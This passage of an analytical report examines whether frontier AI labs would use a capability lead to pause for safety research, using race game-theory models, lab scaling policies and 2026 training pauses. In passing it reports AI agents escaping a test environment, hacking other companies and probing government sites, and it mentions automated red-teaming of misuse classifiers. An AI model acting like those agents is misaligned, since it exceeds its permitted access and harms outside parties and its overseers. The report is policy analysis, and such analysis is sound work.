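| Pause | 6 months | 60% × 6 = 3.6 |
| Pause, but rivals double their pace | 3 months | 60% × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pause, rivals double their pace, and the lab takes 2 months to reorganise | 3 months | 10% × 2 + 60% × 1 = 0.8 |

The pause gives safety researchers six times as much compute as they would otherwise have had in those months, an amount that would have taken them three years to use at the old rate. But half of this gain disappears if the lab's rivals double their pace, which is about the increase METR found at Anthropic over a single year. A slow start would then take away most of the rest, because the lab loses two months to reorganisation however long its lead is.

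The lab could also slow down instead of stopping. If it moved half of its capability compute to safety and its capability research fell to half speed, the lead would last 12 months. Safety would get 35% of the lab's compute, or 4.2 months' worth. Of this, 1.2 months' worth would have gone to safety anyway, so the slowdown would add 3.0 months' worth, the same as a full stop.

Slowing down does better than stopping if halving the compute costs the lab less than half its speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which this is so:

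software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With half the compute and the same labour, the lab would still improve its algorithms at 73% of its old pace. Its lead would last about 22 months, and safety work would get the equivalent of 7.8 months of the lab's full compute. The formula leaves out the effect of smaller training runs, so the slowdown would be greater and the lead would run out sooner. The lab's models would also keep improving, so by the end of the 22 months the safety team would have to deal with a model about 16 months more advanced than the one it started with.

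A lab might not need a lead to do more safety work, because it could take the compute from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays dangerous capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, while taking it from customers doesn't change when those capabilities arrive. In Gan's baseline case, a lab that takes compute from customers early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. This comes within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

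If that is right, a lab that withholds a model could put the compute its customers would have used into safety work without waiting for a pause, though it would lose the revenue. But Gan assumes that safety compute builds knowledge and that this knowledge makes catastrophe less likely. Gan's model shows how much a lab would gain if both assumptions hold, so the case for using a lead for safety work still needs evidence that they do.

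### Whether compute buys safety

The best evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems did the safety research, since this is where a lab can most directly exchange compute for results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended safety problem. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. In 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, they recovered 97% of the performance gap set by the task. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. This shows that a lab can buy progress on a problem like this very cheaply, but not that the agents are better researchers hour for hour, since they worked far more hours than the two people could have.

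AI labour also speeds up testing. Anthropic offers rewards to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It also built an automated system to find them, and compared its results with the human attempts on 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks to months. At that speed, a lab with a three-month lead could test a fix dozens of times instead of once. However, the classifiers guard against misuse by people, and finding a hole in one is easier to score than identifying a model's goals.

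In both experiments, the AI systems worked on a task with a clear score. Much alignment research has no score, so someone has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. Models still seem weak at this. For example, they designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

The need for judgement limits how much safety work a lab can do with a lead. By Josh You's figures, Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 came to almost $10 billion. At that rate, the 3.6 months of full compute in the example would cost about $12 billion, enough for more than 600,000 projects the size of the April experiment. No lab has 600,000 good alignment questions whose answers can be scored, or enough experienced people to judge the answers. Some safety research needs far more compute per project, especially if it involves retraining a large model, but a lab that paused would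 probably run short of good judgement well before it ran short of chips. A pause still gives people with good judgement more time to use it, so its benefit grows in proportion to the time it provides rather than the compute.

### Stopping now or waiting for better models

A common objection to pausing is that the most useful alignment work needs the more capable models that the pause would delay. Researchers can't study a kind of deception that no model can yet carry out. Stronger models are also better research assistants, so a month of safety work next year may achieve more than a month now. Amodei accepts this reasoning for 2023 in his remark about bacteria, and Greenblatt's late pause in Plan C also relies on it.

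One reply is that a lab withholding its best model already has a system well ahead of any the public can see, and has hardly begun to understand it. Researchers had plenty to explain after agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. Until a lab has learned most of what it can from its present model, building a stronger one adds questions and danger. A stronger model would be a better assistant, but also better at misleading the people who rely on it.

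The objection is stronger against a very early pause than against one that starts with today's models. Waiting also has a drawback, because a lead measured in months shrinks when AI speeds everyone up. If better models double the safety work a lab can do in a month, but rivals have also doubled their pace and halved the lead, the lab has gained nothing by waiting. It gains only if AI helps safety research more than it helps the rivals' capability research. That seems doubtful for safety work that depends on judgement, since capability research probably has more tasks with a clear score.

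A lab may not be able to do all its safety work at one well-chosen moment. Suppose an alignment method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of models. Its chance of surviving four generations is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The lab would have to stop and test the method again at every generation, and a six-month lead split among four stops allows about six weeks for each.

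## Whether a bigger lead makes the leader more careful in theory

A lead gives the leading lab time for safety work only if the lab chooses to slow down. Researchers have studied that choice mostly with simple mathematical models, in which competing teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Some of these models support the argument that a bigger lead makes the leader more careful, and others suggest that it could make things worse.

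### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, expected competitors to be closer together if AI developers published their code, algorithms and scientific insights as they went along. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can build systems close to the best.

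A close race makes safety precautions harder for the leader in two ways. First, some safety work may be possible only when the system is nearly finished. In Bostrom's example, a method of controlling the AI takes six months to design, build and test after everything else works. A leader that is two months ahead and does this work loses its lead, perhaps to someone less careful. Second, some precautions make the AI weaker. If a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it and stay ahead.

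Withholding a model is a much smaller step than the secrecy Bostrom discusses, because a lab that sells access to its models already keeps its code and methods secret.

Bostrom also gives several reasons to favour openness. Outside experts can help make a system safe if they can examine it. A developer may need that help more with safety than with capability, because it's easier to fool yourself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Outsiders may also care more about the public good. An unusually conscientious developer might be better off without them, but Bostrom notes that most groups will think they are unusually conscientious whether or not they are. Openness about capabilities also gives society time to prepare. Finally, developers have less reason to rush if they will share in the benefits even if they lose the race.

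A developer could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing early and going secret near the critical period. Research published long before that period would have spread by then anyway, so early openness has little downside. But rivals can't treat openness as a promise to share advanced AI if the developer can end it whenever it likes. Bostrom calls his analysis tentative, but he thinks a closer race makes advanced AI harder to control because the leader can't pause without risking its lead.

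### The race model

A leader that can afford to slow down may still prefer not to. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice as a game with the following rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
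- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The laggard compares two expected payoffs:

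1. If it overtakes, its AI works with a probability of about s − D, so it can expect s − D.
2. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard can expect s(1 − e).

Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − D is no greater than s(1 − e). Rearranged, this means that s must be no greater than D/e. The leader wants its AI to work, so it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake:

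leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and D/e

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. The table applies it to an enmity of 0.8.

| Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Laggard's payoff, whether it overtakes or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 0.20 |

Here a bigger lead does make the leader more careful. Safety rises at a constant rate as the lead grows, reaching its maximum at a lead of 0.8. Lower enmity also increases safety. At an enmity of 0.4, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety of 0.5, so halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead.

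More competitors make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. When enmity is 0.8 and capabilities are spread between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster is 35% with two teams and 60% with five.

We can convert the model's lead into months only if we know how long full precautions would delay the lab. If the delay would be ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months, and two more months of lead would cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. If the delay would be five years, the same two extra months would cut it by only about 4 percentage points. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, so a lab can't tell how much of its lead to use for precautions.

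The hopeful result also depends on the leader having no other use for its lead. In this game, a team gains nothing by winning early or by a wide margin, so it might as well turn all its spare capability into safety. A real lab could use the same advantage to earn more money or get further ahead.

### When rivals can't see the lead

Withholding a model hides the lab's capability as well as protecting it, and Armstrong and colleagues found that information changes how much risk the teams take. They compared three cases. With two teams, the formulas for safety are as follows, with a maximum of 1 in each case:

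| What the teams know | The winner's safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | μ / 2e |
| Only their own capability, x | x / (1 + e) |
| Everyone's capability | D / e |

Surprisingly, disaster is least likely in the model when teams know nothing about their positions in the race, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win it. The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8. A larger μ means that differences in capability matter more relative to what a team can gain by cutting corners.

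| Maximum capability, μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 19% |

Labs in 2026 test their own models constantly, so complete ignorance isn't realistic. Of the other two cases, secrecy, where each team knows only its own capability, is slightly more dangerous than both teams knowing both capabilities when μ is 1, and considerably safer when μ is 4. When teams know both capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever its rival is close behind. Under secrecy, a winner takes large risks only if its capability is low, and a team with low capability rarely wins unless its rival's is low too.

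In this model, a bigger lead makes the leader more careful only if the leader can see its rival's capability. Take a leader with a capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.8. If it knows that its rival's capability is 0.2, it chooses complete safety. If it knows that its rival's capability is 0.9, it chooses a safety of 0.125. If it can't see its rival's capability, it chooses 0.56 in both situations. Secrecy therefore makes this leader more careful in a close race and less careful when it is far ahead, a difference that the averages above don't show. In this model, a lab that withholds an AI system to stop its rival copying it becomes more careful only if it can see that the rival has fallen behind.

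Luck matters too. In the original game the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the winner through a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. With k standing for a team's capability minus its safety,

chance that team 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant of about 2.72, and enmity has a separate symbol. When m is very large, the team with the better score wins almost every time, and the original formula for the leader's safety holds. When m is small, cutting corners hardly improves a team's chances, so both teams take more precautions even when neither is ahead, and a lead is less necessary for safety.

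The effect of secrecy also depends on how much luck affects who wins. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, secrecy is safer than public knowledge only when m is above about 6. They think decisiveness is usually low in early research and rises as people learn how to build the technology. If so, secrecy about capabilities does more harm early in a race and more good near the end.

Their historical cases are also mixed. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked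 one case to illustrate each of four situations, so the cases don't test their model, but they do suggest that rumours of a powerful secret AI system could be worse than either full secrecy or full disclosure.

### A laggard with a chance

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can use the technology or wait to understand it better. The laggard waits if it is hopelessly far behind or wouldn't much mind losing. But if enmity is high and the laggard's inferior version has a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard uses it early and unsafely. The leader may then take more risk to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

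The danger can therefore be greater when one side is somewhat behind than when the two are level. It is often lowest when the gap is so large that the side behind gives up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race, where runners who are level can win honestly and those far behind accept defeat, but a runner who is slightly behind may need to cut a corner to win.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour in people playing a race game. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, although the opponent's previous move was a stronger predictor of their choices. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are modest evidence about how a company would behave.

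Withholding adds at most a few months to a lead, and the leading labs' closest rivals are capable companies that could still win. A lab that goes from two months ahead to four may therefore make its rival more desperate without making it give up. The original model also assumes that a reckless laggard does no harm unless it wins. In reality, a laggard can cause a disaster while it is still behind, and when Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the overall risk went up.

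### When the lead itself makes money

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that a team starts with its lead. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is more advanced than safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

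If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. If it is in between, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

One of the paper's examples falls in this middle range. The leader has just reached the limit of what safety research can handle and is 0.1 ahead of its rival, where 1 is the progress a firm makes in one unit of time at full speed. For each unit of its current profit, the leader can expect a total of 0.345 from racing. If it slows down until the rival catches up and both then race, it gets only 0.340. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the leader gets 0.370 by the paper's formulas. Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on whether it trusts its rival to do the same.

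In the same example, a larger lead makes slowing less attractive. With a lead of 0.5, slowing down at once is worth 0.337, less than racing, even if the rival would cooperate later. Racing becomes the better choice once the lead exceeds about 0.29, because a firm with a large lead that slowed down would lose ground for a long time before its rival caught up and slowed down too. If the danger is high enough, though, slowing at the safety limit is better than racing whatever the size of the lead.

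This is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found. In their model, the leader wants to win a prize once, so any capability beyond what it needs to win is spare. Fudenberg and Koh's leader earns money from its lead every day, so it loses income by slowing down. A lab that depends on selling the best AI model is more like Fudenberg and Koh's leader, while one that expects a single decisive breakthrough and cares mostly about getting it right is more like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

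Fudenberg and Koh probably understate the case for slowing down in one respect, because they assume that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A real lab could speed up that research by moving computing power to it.

### A lead that must last

The way a lab builds its lead also affects how much it learns about safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a developer that races spends less time at each level of capability, so it learns less about the safety of its systems. A lab that gets two months ahead by working faster has therefore already given up some of the safety research that the lead was supposed to make time for. Getting ahead by preventing copying avoids this loss, unless the lab also uses its private model to speed up its capability research.

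In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams race only once, while real labs build one generation of AI systems after another. In the model, a lab with a lead of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.8 would make a single generation completely safe. If it had to make two generations safe without rebuilding its lead in between, and used half the lead on each, each generation would have a safety of 0.5, and the chance of getting through both without a disaster would be 25%.

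A longer race also lets labs respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each of two firms can stop for good, and stopping ends any further risk of disaster. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes beyond a certain level of risk, because each can stop knowing that its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. A leader might therefore stop even with a small lead if its rival could quickly confirm that it had stopped. Withholding capabilities makes this less likely, because rivals can't see as easily whether the leader has stopped.

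### What the leader thinks it could lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster leaves every team with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) questions this, since some disasters might have more limited results, such as a complete ban on the technology. A company has less reason to use its lead to prevent a disaster if it expects to survive one with its other businesses intact. Models based on profit understate a company's reason to be careful if its leaders also care about everyone else's losses.

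The leader also has to judge the danger correctly. In the original model, a team knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. A real lab has to estimate this, and Bostrom's point about self-deception applies most strongly to a lab whose best model few outsiders can examine. If a lab believes its model is already safe, it will see no reason to slow down, however large its lead.

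## What labs have promised and done about stopping

The models differ on whether a leader would slow down, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what the leader wants. The labs' own promises and actions provide some evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote down conditions for stopping years ago, and in 2026 both stopped some of their training.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

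In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

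The clause applies when OpenAI is behind, but it could also make the leader more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, the leader cuts corners on safety only because the laggard might overtake it, and a laggard that has promised to help has no reason to try. But the leader has to know the promise covers it, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and is close to success. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was still competing hard with Anthropic, which calls itself safety-focused and was earning considerably more, so OpenAI evidently didn't think the conditions were met.

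### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's main promise is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, matched levels of danger with the safeguards the company needed before going further. Anthropic said at the time that this implicitly required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still called the 2023 policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

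Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately lists more demanding measures that the whole industry ought to take. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The two lists differ greatly for AI that can automate AI research. Under the industry list, a developer should argue convincingly that even the best-resourced states couldn't steal its model and cause a catastrophe with it, that its own staff (including the chief executive) couldn't misuse the model, and that the model has no dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic's own list consists of work it will do towards this: ambitious security projects, thorough logs of its AI development, alignment tests, and public risk reports with outside review. A company could do everything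 on Anthropic's list and carry on training even if it still couldn't make the argument.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one careful lab pauses while careless ones continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful lab would also fall too far behind to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

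Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post. He had pushed for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to loosen its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to a unilateral pause.

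The collective action argument is weak against a pause shorter than the lab's lead. Any lab can also use it, because every lab can think of a rival it considers less responsible. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise before the promise ever required it to give anything up, which is a reason to discount similar promises from anyone. But a company is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't require it to fall behind its rivals.

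### What Anthropic would do with a lead

The new policy does deal with leads directly. Appendix A sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors:

1. Anthropic is in the lead. It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
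2. Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make that same argument. It will match or exceed their level of safety, and will delay development and deployment until it can.
3. A competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

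The first commitment puts the third claim of the hopeful argument into company policy. It covers development as well as release, so Anthropic couldn't satisfy it just by keeping a model private.

The policy's duty to delay is also narrow. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, and a strong argument for safety would take ten months to produce. The policy requires a delay of less than six months, because the duty lapses once the remaining lead is too small to count as significant. Anthropic may then continue without the argument. The policy doesn't define "significant" or "soon" in months.

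Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead, but it can resume on a change of belief alone. A lab that is unsure of its position would therefore never have to stop. If OpenAI and Google keep their best models private, Anthropic can hardly get clear evidence that neither will soon match it. Withholding may lengthen a lead, but when every lab does it, no lab can be confident enough of its lead for this commitment to apply.

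The part about capability may be closer to being met. Anthropic ties "highly capable" to its threshold for automated research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways a lab can cross that threshold. The first is for the lab's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI progress to run at twice both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without it, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. The trend must also look likely to speed up further. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with AI responsible for most of the acceleration, so the company could plausibly argue that it has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't.

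Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February. Under version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Version 3.4 makes clear that a steady overall rate doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons, sensibly enough, that a steady trend may well stay steady and that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway process. But a company that rewrites its own threshold while approaching it needs outsiders to check the reasoning. Changes to the policy need only the board's approval, in consultation with a trust Anthropic set up to oversee its mission.

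Neither of the commitments to delay applies when Anthropic is roughly level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless. This is among the most dangerous situations in the race models, and many people in the field saw 2026 in roughly these terms. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases Appendix A doesn't cover, which it described as mostly a clarification. The addition leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

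### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, also committed the company to pausing a model's development if the model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its own models because of such a risk.

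OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a partial pause. The company said it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many jobs involving Astra would wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Smaller training runs, tests and work on customer products continued, as did some Astra training that already met the new standards.

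OpenAI's stated reasons were Astra's abilities and the July breach, in which its agents hacked other companies. The Associated Press counts the stoppages after the breach as a single pause, the first of two that year.

The company said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but published no total. Outside experts told Forlini that investigating the breach probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute. 刘 (2026) puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, so even the high estimate equals less than five hours of revenue.

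The ongoing expense of OpenAI's new safety monitoring may matter more than the two-week pause. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it), and the company won't bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. With a fixed budget, OpenAI could run about 17% less of that work, which over a year is equivalent to losing two months of it. Only work limited by inference would slow down this much, and better monitors may need less compute.

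OpenAI was giving up progress on later models while its next products went ahead. SmarterX, an AI consultancy, quotes Altman as writing, "We still expect to ship great new models soon; this impacts further-out releases."

OpenAI stopped again on 25 September, after further incidents involving its agents. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) describes a broader halt than in August, covering training and testing of the latest generation of models and any internal use of them with tools. The halt didn't affect ChatGPT or the service for outside developers. OpenAI abandoned the training run involved in the latest incident and planned a new one with more alignment work. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause"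 again. A fixed two-week stop, by contrast, could end before any safety problem had been solved.

Within days, news followed that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment test results. The decision was about release, and OpenAI was still training later models, apart from the pause already under way. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By shelving the earlier model, OpenAI lost some weeks of sales of a better product but probably little of its lead.

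### What Anthropic stopped or gave up

In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Around two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, following incidents reported in late July. Anthropic may well have made the statement during the pause. The pause and the statement are consistent, because a company can stop some runs to repair its test environments and still think that no general pause is necessary. But the episode shows that outsiders can infer little about what a lab is doing from its public position.

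The clearest case of a lab slowing down without an emergency came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. He said no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic could extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

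Reporters disagreed about what had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release, while Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes delayed training. Amodei's reference to pretraining shows that training was delayed for the next model. Anthropic kept selling the models it had already released and could still use its private ones for research.

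Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that they came from teams that push the frontier forward. Moving staff from such teams to safety work is the kind of change that makes a pause worthwhile. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the earlier group had been moved "indefinitely", so those moves may slow capability work for longer than the six weeks.

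The same announcement included a smaller step directly affecting private models. Amodei wants a law requiring labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. That is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait he wants for all labs, which gives some idea of how much he is willing to slow down alone.

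Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims a longer record of sacrifice, writing that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. In one well-known example, Anthropic had a working version of Claude by summer 2022 and chose not to release it, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude reached the public only in March 2023. Anthropic probably gave up a large commercial opportunity. But it kept developing its models, and OpenAI had finished training the stronger GPT-4 in August 2022, so Anthropic's loss was the chance to be first to market. In 2025 Anthropic also stopped selling to companies controlled from China, which it said cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, though this may have protected its lead rather than reduced it.

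Mowshowitz (2026) gives a more mixed verdict in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. When a company lists its sacrifices, it naturally leaves out the times it chose money instead.

### Whether the moment to stop ever comes

Suppose a lab is four months ahead and intends to stop after its next model. That model turns out to be an excellent research assistant. One more generation would lengthen the lead and make the eventual pause more productive, so the lab puts off stopping. The next model is better still, and the same reasoning applies. The lab keeps postponing the pause without anyone deciding against it, because each advance also looks like the way to stay ahead.

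In his account of Anthropic's strategy, Amodei argues that a safety-focused lab pulls its competitors towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and that it has more influence when it is ahead. He acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. On this view, a lab can use its lead to influence others for as long as it keeps it, so it always has a reason not to give the lead up by pausing. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him of that.

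Some outsiders doubt that AI labs mean what they say about slowing down. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't believe the call was genuine and that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

Investors add to the pressure. When OpenAI paused in August, some of its shareholders were already disappointed that its revenue had grown only 18% in a quarter while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, after which they would have to explain any delay to shareholders who can sell within minutes. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that some investors in Anthropic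 had wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, though another called them credible.

The first test of how investors would react to a delay went surprisingly well. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced its six-week training delay eleven days later. Its shares rose about 7%. I wouldn't read much into one morning's trading, because investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, or may have assumed that six weeks would make no difference to profits. The $81 billion could carry Anthropic through a much longer delay, but the investors who supplied it presumably expect a return.

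The best reply to the objection is that the labs made sacrifices in the recent stops. OpenAI held back its largest training run and took on the ongoing expense of monitoring. Anthropic took senior people off the work that keeps it competitive. A lab that always found a reason to carry on wouldn't have done these things, especially when nothing had gone wrong, as Anthropic says was the case in November.

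Anthropic gave up little, though. Even if the six weeks delay everything that follows, it loses a month and a half of its lead, and probably less, since its researchers can keep improving their algorithms in the meantime and use the improvements in January. Stopping can also save a lab money or help it keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. 刘 reports that online commenters suspect labs could use a safety pause to explain away a disappointing training run. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, but outsiders would have trouble telling such an excuse from a real safety pause.

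A lab that stopped training to finish its safety work would face a harder test if a rival were visibly catching up. None of the stops in 2026 is known to have continued under those conditions.

### What the cases show about leads

It is harder to establish whether these labs were ahead than whether they stopped. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown how far ahead it was in capability. Anthropic led in revenue, which is the easiest measure to compare but a poor guide to capability. Its revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, about 1.7 times OpenAI's.

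| Case | What stopped | Stated reason | Was the lab ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training and the use of some models, plus a slower release of Astra | A breach and a dangerous capability | Behind in revenue; capability lead unknown |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Some training | Incidents during tests | Ahead in revenue; capability lead unknown |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 | Training, testing and some internal use | Further incidents | No evidence of a lead |
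| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Poor results on alignment tests | No evidence of a lead |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The start of pretraining | A higher standard of safety | Ahead in revenue; capability lead unknown |

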